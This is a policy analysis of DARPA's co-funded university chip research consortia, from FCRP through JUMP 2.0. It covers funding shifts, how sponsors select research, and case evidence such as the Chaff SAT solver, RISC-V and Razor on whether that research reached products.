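For fiscal 2026, DARPA moved research from an existing basic-research budget line to a new one, for which it requested $360.5 million. HigherGov, a company that tracks federal spending, names JUMP 2.0 as part of the old line, which had $293 million in fiscal 2025. HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences* shows a request of zero for that line in 2026. HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities* describes the main microelectronics effort in the new line as a consortium with universities and industry that works on analog hardware, memory, data storage and energy efficiency.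 This is almost certainly JUMP 2.0. A DARPA share of $20 million would be about 5.5 percent of the new line.

The Pentagon published its request for fiscal 2027 in April 2026. The summary volume, the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), is organized by whole budget lines, so a change to one program the size of JUMP 2.0 would be hard to see in it. (The administration began calling the Defense Department the Department of War in 2025.)

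The centers' awards run until the end of 2027. SRC called for JUMP 2.0 proposals on December 22, 2021, about a year before the centers opened, and the calls for earlier programs came roughly nine to twelve months before their centers opened. On that schedule, a call for a program starting in January 2028 would come between late December 2026 and April 2027. By early December 2026, before the call, the sponsors would need to have largely settled the themes and each sponsor's share of the funding.

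### What happened to other public money for chip research

While JUMP 2.0 continued, a much larger federal chip research effort collapsed. The CHIPS Act of 2022 gave the Commerce Department $39 billion for chip factories and $11 billion for research. None of this money goes to JUMP 2.0, and Commerce has no part in the program. DARPA pays the federal share from the Pentagon's budget.

SRC, however, had a stake in both. In January 2025 Commerce awarded it $285 million, more than the five-year budget of JUMP 2.0, to run an institute, SMART USA. The institute was to develop digital twins, which are computer models of factories and machines that engineers keep up to date with live measurements. Engineers can test a change on the model before making it in a factory, where a mistake may ruin many wafers. SRC signed up more than 100 companies and universities and planned seven regional hubs.

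Commerce ended the award in December 2025. In an update to NIST's *Notice of Funding Opportunity* (2024), the department said only that it had "opted to terminate" the award and would keep building a portfolio of investments. Its officials later told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, that the institute did not match the administration's priorities. Commerce had paid out $17.3 million by then, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026). The institute closed in February 2026, and SRC laid off more than two-thirds of its employees.

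Many of the people laid off had probably been hired specifically for the institute. JUMP 2.0 also needs few staff at SRC. In 2023 Younkin listed a director, a program manager and a coordinator as its contacts. Even so, losing that many employees is a serious setback for an organization that would have to prepare the next program the following year.

GAO reported in August 2026 that Commerce had canceled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion. Nearly all of that was a $7.4 billion award to Natcast, a non-profit that was to run a national center with shared research facilities. Commerce decided that the government had set up Natcast illegally, and Natcast closed in September 2025. Commerce also ended one of three $100 million awards for advanced packaging and had not decided on the other two. As a result, public money for the kind of work CHIMES does became scarcer. Commerce kept 64 research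 projects running at NIST, its standards agency. GAO recommended that Commerce write detailed plans for meeting the law's requirements, and Commerce agreed.

Commerce has since put research money into individual companies, often in exchange for shares in them. GAO counted three new awards worth $900 million and about $2 billion in preliminary awards for quantum computing. *Commerce Department Signs $874M in CHIPS Act R&D Incentives* (Jamison, 2026) reported further agreements in July, including one with GlobalFoundries. In November the department finalized an award of up to $38 million to Diraq, a quantum computing company (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq*, 2026).

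This approach has little to offer a program like JUMP 2.0. A university center has no shares to sell, and rival companies pay for it because none of them will own the results. When Commerce ended SMART USA, two Democrats on the House science committee, Zoe Lofgren and Haley Stevens, objected to the change. They argued that established companies would be unwilling to trade equity for research money, and that few would want a partner that "cancels its obligations on a whim" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2025). As members of the opposition party, they had reason to put it strongly, but SRC's members had just seen the government abandon a five-year commitment after eleven months. DARPA has a much better record with them, having helped pay for the shared centers under every administration since 1998.

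## How funding shares and selection rules shaped the research agenda

DARPA is by far the largest single sponsor of the shared centers, but it has never chosen them alone. It has to agree with companies that want different things, first on what research to request from universities and then on which teams to fund. Those two decisions, and the rules for making them, have shaped the research agenda more than the sponsors' funding shares have.

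### From a needs document to a five-year award

Each program has a Science Advisory Board that includes two technical experts from each company and members from the government. According to *Lessons Learned from Public-Private Partnerships* (Peña, Slusarczuk and colleagues, 2021), a study for DARPA, JUMP's board debated which subjects the centers should cover, and the Governing Council, whose members are more senior, approved the result. For JUMP 2.0, SRC published the list of subjects as a needs document with its call for proposals.

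A month after the call, SRC held a workshop where professors could look for partners. Teams had to submit white papers (preliminary proposals) of no more than six pages by March 7, 2022. SRC told them to name at most half of their professors, and never more than ten, leaving the other places open. Professors without a team could submit a two-page paper on a single project. SRC would not fund such a project separately, but it gave the names of promising applicants to the teams it invited to the next round, as candidates for the open places.

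SRC took seven weeks to answer the white papers. The invited teams got comments from the companies and DARPA and then had about eight weeks to write full proposals. The council was due to choose among the proposals in August, about four months before the centers opened.

The procedure for STARnet was similar, except that the sponsors could also bring whole teams together. DARPA's *Focused Center Research Program (FCRP) Research Announcement* (2012) offered promising teams a chance to discuss combining their centers. It listed seven research areas of equal technical importance, and the sponsors funded six centers. The sponsors therefore continued to shape the agenda after publishing it, since none of the six centers had design tools or very high-frequency analog devices as its main subject, although both were on the list.

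The sponsors' comments on white papers probably matter more than they appear to. Teams seeking funding have a strong incentive to follow advice on how to "strengthen" their proposals, and outsiders see only the resulting centers.

Awards last up to five years, partly so that doctoral students have time to finish. Halfway through, the sponsors can redirect some of the money without a new competition. Under JUMP, according to Peña and colleagues, the board spent six months on this midpoint review. Each center could then move up to 20 percent of its remaining funds, and the board could move up to 10 percent of what remained in the program. JUMP's new projects started in January 2021, when about $80 million of its $200 million was left, so the centers could move up to about $16 million and the board about $8 million, together 12 percent of the whole budget. These limits protect students from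 losing their funding halfway through a degree, but they also mean the sponsors make most of their choices before the research starts.

### Who votes

JUMP had 12 member companies by 2021, after SK hynix, a South Korean memory manufacturer, joined the original 11. The companies therefore had 24 experts on the board. An SRC employee chaired both the board and the council.

Peña and colleagues do not say how many members the government had, or whether larger funders had more votes. These details could determine who controlled the program. DARPA paid about 40 percent of JUMP's cost, and the average company paid about 5 percent. If votes were proportional to funding, DARPA and the three defense contractors would hold about 55 percent and could outvote everyone else. If each expert had one vote, the contractors would have 6 of the companies' 24 votes, and the government would need at least 13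 members to form a majority with them.

Every company gets seats for two experts regardless of its membership fee, which favors companies that pay little. SRC bases some fees on a company's chip revenue and negotiates others.

DARPA's formal position may have weakened over time. In the 2012 call, the "Consortium" whose Governing Council would choose the centers included DARPA. In the 2021 call, the same word covers only the industrial participants, who act "in cooperation with" DARPA. Peña and colleagues also describe JUMP's council as high-level representatives of companies. The difference may just be loose drafting, since DARPA reviewed the proposals in both cases. DARPA hardly needs a vote to block a center it dislikes, because the companies know it can stop paying. But threatening to leave is a clumsy way to get a particular center approved, so for that DARPA has to persuade the companies'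 experts.

DARPA's program managers had another $2 million a year for special projects inside JUMP's centers, which probably explains why the agency's budget line for JUMP was larger than its share of the pool. DARPA could thus choose by itself what work to fund with about a ninth of its $18 million a year.

### What the sponsors may do with the results

Universities own the patents that come out of the centers. Every company that helps fund the program gets the same royalty-free, non-exclusive license, no matter how much it contributes, so a company can use the inventions but so can rivals that also fund the program.

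These terms limit what a sponsor can gain by steering the research. A company might push for a new kind of memory because it owns memory factories, but it cannot use the program to get a memory patent that its competitors lack. It will pursue such patents in its own labs, leaving the shared centers with subjects where companies accept having no advantage over their rivals.

Patents that predate a professor's work at a center are harder to deal with. If a professor patents a way of making a device, joins a center, and then improves the method with the sponsors' money, the companies get a free license to the improvement, but using it may still infringe the original patent. SRC therefore asks applicants to identify any such "blocking" patents in their white papers.

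In nCORE, JUMP's sister program with the same member companies, SRC tried around 2018 to get free licenses to the older patents as well. The universities and the National Science Foundation (NSF) refused, and the dispute delayed NSF's funding. Peña and colleagues expected the old terms to survive, but they thought projects with blocking patents might be less likely to win funding. If so, the rule steers money away from professors who have already patented a key step, even though they may be the best people to continue the work.

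### Engineers who follow the research

Once a center opens, the companies influence it mostly through the liaisons. Younkin counted 157 liaisons for STARnet, or 0.7 per professor, and 542 for JUMP, or 3.3 per professor. JUMP 2.0 had 251 in its first year, or 1.8 per professor.

These numbers don't measure how much time liaisons spend on the work, and some of JUMP's 542 liaisons may have done little more than attend an occasional meeting. In SRC's earlier Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, companies sent "assignees" who were supposed to work full-time in the university laboratories, and SRC gave the companies a rebate on their fees for each one. SRC dropped this arrangement when JUMP began. Liaisons get no such support and decide for themselves how much to take part. Researchers and assignees thought the older system had moved the research forward, but Peña and colleagues point out that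 the companies apparently did not value it enough to keep paying for it themselves.

The companies have far more people in contact with the researchers than DARPA does. Each of JUMP 2.0's seven centers has one DARPA mentor and an average of 36 company liaisons. SRC requires the centers to meet liaisons about individual tasks, hold annual reviews and make it easier for sponsors to hire students. Companies can also influence research without a vote, because a doctoral student who hopes to work at Intel will listen carefully when an Intel engineer says which problem matters.

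### What changed between 2012 and 2021

SRC reused much of the text of the STARnet call in the JUMP 2.0 call nearly ten years later, so the differences are easy to find.

| | 2012 call (STARnet) | 2021 call (JUMP 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Beyond the industry's roadmap | 8 to 12 years |
| Subjects | Seven areas; a proposal could cover several | Seven themes; one for each center |
| First criterion | Scientific and technical merit | Scientific and technical merit |
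| Third criterion | Contribution to "the Consortium missions" | Impact on the needs of the industry sponsors and DARPA |
| New researchers | No quota | At least 25 percent new to SRC and at least 25 percent early in their careers |
| Maximum funding | $40 million a year | $5 million to $7 million a year for each center |

Almost any good chip research could serve a mission such as improving electronics. The new wording referred to needs, which are more specific, and in 2021 applicants had a document listing them. This gave sponsors a firmer reason to reject a strong proposal that none of them could use.

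Both calls list their criteria in order of importance but give no weights, and a criterion in third place can still decide the outcome. If merit counted for 30 percent of the score and the sponsors' needs for 20 percent, a proposal with 9 out of 10 for merit and 5 for needs would get 3.7 points from the two together. One with 8 and 9 would get 4.2 and win, if the proposals were equal on everything else. Most proposals in the final round are probably excellent science, so the lower-ranked criteria are likely to separate them.

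The research horizon changed less than it seems. The roadmap looked about 15 years ahead, so research "beyond" it should have become useful after about 2027. But the 2012 call also asked for tools to build systems that would arrive within ten years, and SRC was soon giving the whole program's horizon as 10 to 15 years. Stated horizons are also imprecise. In different parts of their study, Peña and colleagues put JUMP's at 3 to 7 years, 5 to 10 years and 10 to 20 years.

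The quotas were a significant change from earlier practice. Professors who already work with SRC know its sponsors and can guess what they want, which gives them an advantage unrelated to the quality of their ideas. JUMP 2.0's centers have about 20 professors each, so a typical team needed five who had never worked for SRC and five who were untenured or had received tenure within the past three years. The same five people could meet both requirements. These professors still had to work on themes the sponsors had picked, so the quotas probably affected who did the research more than what it was about.

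### What a dollar buys

Sponsors often justify shared research by its leverage, which is the total budget divided by what one sponsor pays. In 2004 the government contributed $10 million of FCRP's $29 million budget, so its leverage was 2.9. DARPA's leverage was 2.5 under both STARnet and JUMP. The 12 companies in JUMP paid an average of $10 million each toward its $200 million budget, so the average company's leverage was 20.

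This gap helps explain how such different companies can agree on a program. A company with a leverage of 20 gets its money's worth if it values a twentieth of the research at what it cost. Even JUMP's smallest center, at $33 million, cost more than three times what the average company paid for the whole program. A memory manufacturer could care about only one of the six centers, the one that worked on memory, and still get more than it paid for. DARPA would have to find two-fifths of the research worth its cost. Sponsors in this position would probably agree on a set of centers with something for everybody, which is roughly what JUMP was.

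Leverage is easy to overstate, however, because it counts money that the other sponsors might have spent anyway. If one average company had left JUMP and the rest had stayed, the program would have lost $2 million of its $40 million a year. Each dollar from that company gave it access to $20 of research but increased total funding by only one dollar. DARPA's true leverage depends on whether the companies would continue without it, which is unknown because DARPA has never left.

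### Does the larger payer set the agenda?

It seems obvious that whoever pays more should decide more. The history of the four programs gives this idea surprisingly little support.

When FCRP began, the sponsors tied each center to one of the roadmap's main subjects and promised, as SSTI reported, "the optimal balance of creative freedom and targeted objectives." Over the next eight years, the government's share rose from a quarter to half, but the existing centers kept their themes. Under STARnet, the research moved further away from the companies' immediate problems even though their share rose to 60 percent. Under JUMP, the shares stayed the same, but the sponsors reorganized the program around applications and shortened its time horizon.

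Four programs are a small sample, and the funding shares may not reflect a bargain between DARPA and the companies. In 2013 DARPA said openly that it did not want to pay for ordinary scaling. The companies may have accepted longer-term research to keep DARPA in the program. In that case DARPA's money did matter, but because DARPA could withdraw $16 million a year rather than because it paid 40 percent instead of 50.

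The end of the roadmap cannot explain the changes in STARnet, because the sponsors were already asking for "off-Roadmap opportunities" in 2012, four years before the roadmap's last edition. It is a much better explanation for the changes in JUMP, since the companies were writing a new list of research needs just as the roadmap ended.

JUMP's members also had less in common than their predecessors. Peña and colleagues sorted them into companies that design and make their own chips, a company that only designs them, one that only makes them, a materials supplier and three defense contractors, but were unsure how to classify IBM. With scaling slower, a better transistor was no longer every member's top priority.

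Khan made a similar argument with his thesis supervisors, David Hounshell and Erica Fuchs, in a 2018 article in *Nature Electronics*. They argued that as scaling ended, companies were moving toward different technologies, many of which would be profitable in the short term. Rivals therefore had less reason to jointly fund a general successor to the silicon transistor, and the government would have to do more. Khan's thesis had concluded that existing institutions might not be able to cope. Its main evidence was the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, which the industry set up to find that successor but had not produced one by the end of 2017.

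The failure is weak evidence against the institution, because nobody else has found a successor either. A successor may not exist, or may need decades more work under any kind of management. The funding record is more useful evidence. More companies joined JUMP than STARnet, so their interests had not diverged enough to keep them out. But their combined payment did not rise, so there is no sign that they were willing to commit more money to a common goal.

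A comparison with nCORE shows the importance of selection rules. Federal agencies paid more than half of nCORE's cost, and the government was the senior partner in both parts of the program. In the part funded by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the companies and the government chose the centers together, much as they did under JUMP. In the part funded by NSF, the foundation used its normal peer review, with at most one panelist from industry, and the companies then decided whether to add money. The companies were much happier with the first part, where they had helped to choose. Some saw little value in the NSF projects, which they considered remote from their own goals.

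There is a good case for letting companies help select projects. In their wider study, Peña and colleagues found that companies value results less when they have no part in selecting the projects. Engineers who picked a project are more likely to follow it and to hire the students who worked on it, and member companies that feel ignored can leave. SRC has kept its members paying for more than 40 years. But the sponsors' lasting satisfaction doesn't prove that the long-term research is good, because they might be just as satisfied with a program that trained excellent engineers but produced no surprising results.

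The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Consortia Analysis and Recommendations Trade Study* (2017) advised the government to follow industry's lead while keeping its independence. It also argued that most such programs were too small, because companies hardly notice a program whose yearly budget is less than 1 percent of an industry leader's. It recommended $200 million to $300 million a year for ten years. JUMP's $40 million a year was about 0.3 percent of the nearly $13 billion that Intel spent on research and development in 2016. By this standard, DARPA could not have steered the industry even with complete control of JUMP, yet TSMC and Samsung paid to join it. The institute had based its figure largely on organizations with their own buildings and equipment, such as SEMATECH, which cost much more than professors and students.

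### How DARPA gets its way without a majority

Erica Fuchs argues in *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* that DARPA's influence depends more on its program managers than on its budget. She first published it in 2010, after about 50 interviews with managers, professors and people in industry. She wrote "It's not about the funding" in her slides for *The Role of DARPA in Seeding and Encouraging Technology Trajectories*.

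One of her examples is silicon-germanium, a material that makes faster transistors. In the 1990s Jason Woo, a professor at UCLA, showed a DARPA manager a two-point graph of how the material's electrical properties changed as the share of germanium rose. The manager replied that two dots did not make a program, and Woo faxed him a third the next day. The manager gave Woo a small grant and IBM about $2 million for similar work. DARPA then required the researchers it funded to present their results to one another at workshops, so groups that would normally have kept quiet learned what the others were doing. IBM took DARPA's interest as a sign that the idea was sound and started to spend its own money.

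None of this requires a majority on any board. The manager knew what several secretive groups were working on, while the groups did not know this about each other, and a modest grant from him could influence people with much larger budgets. Fuchs found that DARPA's managers worked much the same way after 2001, when the agency shifted money from universities to established companies, though they now used the workshops to help competitors agree on a direction.

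Her evidence comes mainly from participants, and she chose four technologies that had either reached production or looked important to experts. Such a study can show how DARPA's managers succeed, but not how often they back projects that fail. Some of her interviewees also had doubts. One, from an established computer company, said that most of the work its laboratories did with DARPA money had never produced anything of commercial value. A professor complained that the companies at one workshop were "all doing the same thing."

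The shared centers also give a DARPA manager less freedom than Woo's manager had. Yerger's *A Case Study on DARPA* lists the features that admirers usually credit for the agency's success, including its autonomy, small size and limited terms for program managers. DARPA gives up much of its autonomy when it joins a program with a dozen companies. It keeps the personal connections, and Woo later became a DARPA program manager and the mentor of JUMP 2.0's center for new devices. The limited terms may be a disadvantage here, because managers typically stay for three to five years, and a mentor who has spent two years getting to know a center's professors and the companies' liaisons may well leave before the center closes.

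## What reached products, and how anyone knows

At a DARPA conference in 2023, Todd Younkin, chief executive of the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), summarized what the shared centers had produced. He counted papers, patents and students, listed new DARPA programs that he traced to the centers, and gave a few examples of research that companies or the Pentagon had taken up. Even if all his numbers are right, each kind of evidence has limits. Younkin was also partly reporting on his own work, since he had been STARnet's program manager, according to SRC's *STARnet Management Team*.

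| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and patents | Professors did original work | Whether anyone used it |
| Graduates hired by sponsors | Skills and knowledge moved into companies | Whether the companies would have hired the same people anyway |
| Later government programs | Officials kept paying for the subject | Whether the centers gave them the idea |
| A result traced into a product | Somebody used the research | How much credit the centers deserve, and how many other projects failed |

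### Papers and patents

Younkin gave these totals for the two programs that had ended:

| | STARnet | JUMP |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 51 | 35 |
| Professors | 223 | 163 |
| Students | 1,218 | 1,593 |
| Papers | 6,808 | 6,224 |
| Patent applications | 180 | 122 |
| Patents issued | 90 | 20 |

He marked the paper and patent counts in one column "to date", as expected for JUMP, which had ended only months earlier. The university counts confirm which column is which, since DARPA (2018) announced JUMP with more than 30 universities and had counted 46 in STARnet by 2017.

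The patent counts for STARnet and JUMP can't be compared fairly, because the patent office often takes two years or more to decide on an application. STARnet's count was more than four times JUMP's, but STARnet had been over for more than five years, while many of JUMP's applications were probably still pending. JUMP 2.0 shows the same delay. It had 11 applications and no patents in 2023. By February 2026 it had 53 applications and 16 patents, according to Semiconductor Research Corporation's *Joint University Microelectronics Program 2.0*.

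Applications are a better basis for comparison, since researchers file most of them while a program is running. JUMP had a third fewer than STARnet, but it also had fewer professors. The rate was about 0.8 applications per professor under STARnet and 0.75 under JUMP, so there is little sign of a real decline.

The paper counts are harder to interpret because professors usually have several grants and thank all their funders, so more than one funder can count the same paper. JUMP spent about $33,000 per paper on its list, which would support a doctoral student for less than half a year, so other grants probably covered part of the work.

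DARPA has not added a better measure. The performance metrics section of its budget documents only refers readers back to DARPA's own lists of accomplishments and plans. *Knowledge Transfer Indicators*, from the federal science statistics office, NCSES, suggests some alternatives: papers that professors write with company researchers, patents that cite academic papers, and licenses that companies take on university patents. The first two would work well for the shared centers, but licenses would not, because sponsors get them automatically.

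### Graduates

SRC has always treated students as one of its main products. The citation for its National Medal of Technology and Innovation begins with praise for its "university research force", according to the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation's page.

The centers give sponsors many chances to recruit students. More than 150 people attended the 2024 review of CogniSense, JUMP 2.0's center for sensors. About 120 were researchers and students, and the others included staff from TSMC, Intel, IBM, Samsung and Raytheon, according to Georgia Tech's *CogniSense Holds Second Annual Review* (2024). A company that meets a student at several reviews learns more about them than it would from a job interview.

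Younkin counted students, however, not how many of them went to work for sponsors. That number would also need to be compared with hiring among similar students outside the program. If 40 percent of JUMP's students joined a sponsor, but so did 30 percent of similar students in the same departments with no connection to JUMP, the program would account for only the 10-point difference, or about 160 of its 1,593 students. It might still have made the others better engineers, but a hiring figure would not measure that.

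### Did the centers lead to new DARPA programs?

Younkin's list, titled "Long-range Innovation That Drives New DARPA Programs", has nine programs under STARnet and seven under JUMP. The title implies that the centers caused the programs, but at least three of the dates are inconsistent with that.

IDEA aimed to automate chip layout, POSH supported reusable open-source circuit designs, and DSSoC developed chips that combine many kinds of specialized processor. Younkin put all three beneath JUMP. DARPA called for proposals for these programs in September 2017, before JUMP's centers opened in January 2018, so research at those centers cannot have inspired them. Earlier centers or the talks about JUMP might have. Younkin may simply have grouped DARPA's programs by period.

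The programs beneath STARnet did come after its centers. One of them, CRAFT, was meant to make custom military chips faster to design. Linton Salmon, who managed STARnet for DARPA, also ran CRAFT. He may have taken ideas from the centers into CRAFT, or he may have already had those ideas and pursued them through both.

Two other cases have better support. FRANC, which combined memory and computing, funded research by Naresh Shanbhag and Jian-Ping Wang that was close to what they had done as directors of STARnet centers. 3DSoC funded the $61 million project on stacked chips with carbon-nanotube transistors. Max Shulaker, who led the project at MIT, had been a student at Stanford when he and his colleagues built a working computer from 178 nanotube transistors in 2013. They acknowledged support from FCRP, STARnet and the National Science Foundation (NSF). In both cases the same people worked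 on the same technology in successive programs, so the centers very likely influenced the later work, although this does not show that DARPA would have ignored nanotubes without them.

A follow-on program is also not yet a product. It shows that an official thought the research deserved more money, and at DARPA that official may already have been overseeing it.

### A solver that changed how engineers check chips

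Chaff is the clearest case of research from a shared center entering everyday industrial use. Sharad Malik's group at Princeton developed the program around 2000, when Princeton belonged to Berkeley's Gigascale center. Chaff solves satisfiability problems. Given conditions on true-or-false variables, it finds values that meet all the conditions or proves that no such values exist.

Engineers can put many questions about chips into this form. To check a redesigned circuit, for example, they ask whether any input would make its output differ from the old circuit's. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent.

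A solver cannot try every combination, so it has to rule out most of them by logic. Suppose the conditions are:

- A is false or B is true
- B is false or C is true
- A is false or C is false

The solver guesses that A is true. The first condition then forces B to be true and the second forces C to be true, which breaks the third. A must therefore be false, so the solver can skip half of all combinations. GRASP, a solver from the University of Michigan, had shown in 1996 how to learn from failed guesses in this way on large problems.

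Chaff made the process much faster. Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues reported in *Chaff* (2001) that solvers usually spent more than 90 percent of their time working out forced values. A condition with 100 alternatives forces a value only when 99 of them have failed. Chaff tracks only two of the alternatives and ignores the condition until one of those two fails, whereas the obvious method updates a counter at every failure. Chaff then looks for a replacement that has not failed, and if there is none, the other tracked alternative must be true. For its next guess, Chaff favors variables involved in recent failures.

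On one set of 100 processor verification problems, Chaff solved all of them in 457 seconds. SATO, another leading solver, failed to finish 32 of the first 41 within the time limit. On hard problems from chip design, Chaff was generally 10 to 100 times as fast as competing solvers.

The Chaff paper has no funding acknowledgment. On his Princeton web page in 2002, Malik listed the Gigascale center first among his funders, followed by NSF, a New Jersey state commission, Agere, NEC and Fujitsu. The center therefore contributed, but neither source shows how much of Chaff it paid for.

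There is strong evidence that industry uses SAT solvers. Malik and Zhang (2009), in *Boolean Satisfiability from Theoretical Hardness to Practical Success*, describe solvers in commercial tools that test chips and compare circuits, and in Microsoft's software for checking device drivers. Both men had worked on Chaff, and Malik later directed the Gigascale center, according to IEEE CEDA's *Sharad Malik*. But people with no such stake also consider Chaff important. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, call GRASP and Chaff the two pillars of a revolution in the field, and in 2009 the CAV conference on computer-aided verification gave a joint award to the creators of both.

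Industry mostly adopted Chaff's methods rather than the program itself, because better solvers soon replaced it. Malik and Zhang compared solvers on a set of hardware and software problems. GRASP took more than 500 times as long as the best solver of 2007, and the 2001 version of Chaff took 33.5 times as long. Chaff was thus at least 15 times as fast as GRASP, and other groups made the rest of the improvement.

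People also took the methods with them to companies. Lintao Zhang thanked three researchers in his doctoral thesis for their help during his work with NEC. The Design Automation Conference later listed him at Microsoft Research, and Matthew Moskewicz at Berkeley and Cadence, which sells chip design software. Of the other two student authors, one had gone to a company that makes display equipment and the other to a venture capital group.

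### RISC-V and the problem of many funders

RISC-V is a bigger commercial success than Chaff, but the shared centers contributed less to it. It is an instruction set, which defines the basic commands a processor can carry out and the pattern of bits for each. In RISC-V, a command to add two numbers takes 32 bits. Seventeen of them specify addition, and the other 15 identify three of the processor's 32 storage slots, two for the inputs and one for the result, with five bits for each.

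Software runs only on processors that can carry out its instructions, so whoever controls a popular instruction set can charge for its use or refuse to license it. Berkeley researchers designed the RISC-V instruction set in 2010 for their own work and then let anyone use it for free. Companies can also add their own instructions. Nvidia expected to ship about a billion RISC-V processor cores in 2024, as small controllers inside its larger chips.

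The RISC-V manual acknowledges C-FAR, STARnet's center for computer architecture, along with Microsoft, Intel, the University of California, the Department of Energy and two other DARPA programs. C-FAR opened in 2013, about three years after the RISC-V project began and two years after the team published the first version of the instruction set. It can therefore claim to have supported RISC-V's later development, but not its invention.

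Nvidia was also among the companies that supported the Berkeley laboratories directly, so it did not need STARnet, which it did not fund, to learn about RISC-V. A sponsor that counted every Nvidia chip as a STARnet success would be taking credit that half a dozen other funders could also claim.

### A promising circuit that companies tested but did not widely adopt

Razor, a circuit from the University of Michigan, catches errors in low-voltage processors like those the Gigascale center studied. An engineer from ARM, which designs most of the world's phone processors, co-wrote the paper *Razor* (Ernst, Kim and colleagues, 2003).

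A processor stores the result of each step when its clock ticks. If the voltage is too low, the result may arrive late, and the processor stores the wrong value. Razor stores the result a second time a moment later and compares the two. If they differ, it uses the later value and repeats the affected steps.

If the clock ticks every nanosecond and Razor checks again half a nanosecond later, it will catch a result that takes 1.3 nanoseconds but miss one that takes 1.6. Chen, Roy and Koh pointed out this limit in later work on the same kind of circuit, and acknowledged the Gigascale center and SRC for that work.

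In simulations of individual circuits, Razor cut energy use by up to 64.2 percent and slowed the circuits by less than 3 percent, according to Blaauw (2004). The largest saving corresponds to running at about 60 percent of normal voltage. Razor's extra hardware added 3.1 percent to the prototype processor's energy use when there were no errors.

Razor's weakness is that correcting an error takes time. Samanta, Venkataraman and colleagues note in *Elastic Timing Scheme for Energy-Efficient and Robust Performance* that designers of real-time systems avoid Razor for this reason. A car's brake controller, for example, has to respond by a fixed deadline, however many errors its processor makes.

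ARM later built a test processor with this kind of error correction and reported in 2011 that it used about half the power at one gigahertz. But ARM has not made the technique a standard part of its processors. Manufacturers would have to test chips that are allowed to make mistakes, and they have found simpler ways to adjust the voltage. Razor had a large influence on research, and most university circuits never get as far as a company's test chip, but this is not evidence of a successful product.

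### The FinFET came from DARPA, but not from these programs

The FinFET is probably the most important transistor to come out of an American university in the past 30 years. In an ordinary flat transistor, the gate lies on top of the silicon and has little control deep below the surface. When the transistor is very short, the drain voltage also affects the barrier that should stop the current, especially at that depth, so the transistor leaks even when it is off.

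A FinFET has a thin vertical wall of silicon, the fin, with the gate on both sides and across the top. Intel's first commercial fins were about 8 nanometers wide, so no silicon in them was more than 4 nanometers from the gate. They were about 34 nanometers high, so current could flow along 34 + 8 + 34 = 76 nanometers of surface, although each fin and the gap beside it took up only about 60 nanometers of the chip's width.

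DARPA asked for ideas for extremely small transistors in 1996 and funded the Berkeley team of Chenming Hu, Jeffrey Bokor and Tsu-Jae King in 1997, before FCRP began. Digh Hisamoto, who had built a similar transistor at Hitachi in 1989, joined them as a visitor. The team presented its first devices in 1998, and Intel began selling processors with this type of transistor in 2012.

The FinFET's success is excellent evidence that DARPA can fund useful university research on transistors. But DARPA did not need a council of companies to agree to that funding, so the success does not support the shared model in particular.

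An evaluator may have to wait many years to see whether research reaches a product. Intel's product came 14 years after the first Berkeley devices, a gap much longer than any of the programs that came after FCRP. By that standard, JUMP 2.0 is far too young to judge. In December 2025, CogniSense had finished its groundwork and was planning to combine its parts into a proof of concept, according to Georgia Tech's *CogniSense Holds Third Annual Review* (2025).

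### Two of SRC's own examples

Younkin's examples from JUMP include a glass package that ASCENT passed to SHIP, a Defense Department program for advanced chip packaging. A package holds chips and connects them to everything else. ASCENT's researchers embedded a chip in a sheet of glass and put an antenna for signals at 110 to 170 gigahertz on the same sheet.

At such frequencies, even short connections waste a lot of power. If a connection loses 7 percent of the signal per millimeter, 93 percent is left after one millimeter but only about half after 10. Placing the chip next to its antenna avoids most of the loss. Glass also absorbs less of the signal than ordinary silicon does, and manufacturers can make it in large, very flat sheets.

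Younkin said the package had been transferred to SHIP. This is a real result, because people outside the university thought the work was worth continuing. But he named no radar or radio that uses the package, and packaging programs are meant to develop prototypes. With the transfer, ASCENT's work reached about the stage the FinFET was at when companies began developing it themselves.

His other example comes from CRISP, where Tajana Rosing of UC San Diego worked with Intel on hyperdimensional computing. This method represents each item, such as a word or an image, as a very long string of bits. Intel published its own account, which it called a "success story".

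Two random strings of 10,000 bits agree in about 5,000 places, rarely more than 150 above or below that, so a computer can very reliably tell related strings from unrelated ones. To learn to recognize a spoken word, it turns several recordings of the word into strings and combines them into one by majority vote at each position. It then turns each new recording into a string, compares it with the stored string for every word, and picks the closest.

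The method tolerates faulty hardware. If 10 percent of the bits in a 10,000-bit string are wrong, the string still matches the original in 9,000 places, far more than the 5,000 expected by chance. The method also needs only simple operations on bits, which small circuits inside a memory chip can do, so it suited CRISP. But simple versions are much less accurate than large neural networks on difficult tasks such as recognizing objects in photographs.

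Pentti Kanerva had developed the basic idea long before CRISP opened, and Intel sells no mainstream processor designed around it. The collaboration did help start further research. Rosing now directs PRISM, a JUMP 2.0 center. DARPA's HyDDENN program, which Younkin listed beneath JUMP, studied a related approach. The success Intel described was a productive research partnership, which is valuable to a company even when it doesn't lead to a product.

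### A bet that failed

C-SPIN, STARnet's center for spin devices, spent much of its effort on all-spin logic, which researchers at Purdue had proposed in 2010. Each bit is stored as the direction in which a tiny magnet points. An electric current through one magnet puts electrons with aligned spins into a copper strip. This spin alignment spreads along the strip to the next magnet and can flip it, so the signal can travel without a net flow of charge between the magnets.

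Spins, however, quickly lose their direction in copper. The fraction that still has its direction after a distance L is about e^(−L/λ), where λ is roughly 0.4 micrometers at room temperature. That is about 61 percent after 0.2 micrometers, 8 percent after one micrometer, and practically none after 10 micrometers, which is a short distance on a chip.

Designers can insert another magnet every 0.4 micrometers to renew the signal, but then a 10-micrometer connection needs 25 of them. If each takes a nanosecond to flip, the signal takes 25 nanoseconds to arrive, while an ordinary wire carries it in a small fraction of one nanosecond. Nobody has built a competitive processor with spin logic.

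One failure does not make the program a poor investment. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *American Semiconductor Research* estimates that the industry needs a large portfolio of early projects for one or two to reach mass production, so most research at a good center should never get that far. A list of successes therefore proves little unless the sponsors publish the failures too. With 25 centers and thousands of projects, SRC could have found a few impressive examples even if the program had been badly managed.

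### What independent evaluators have found

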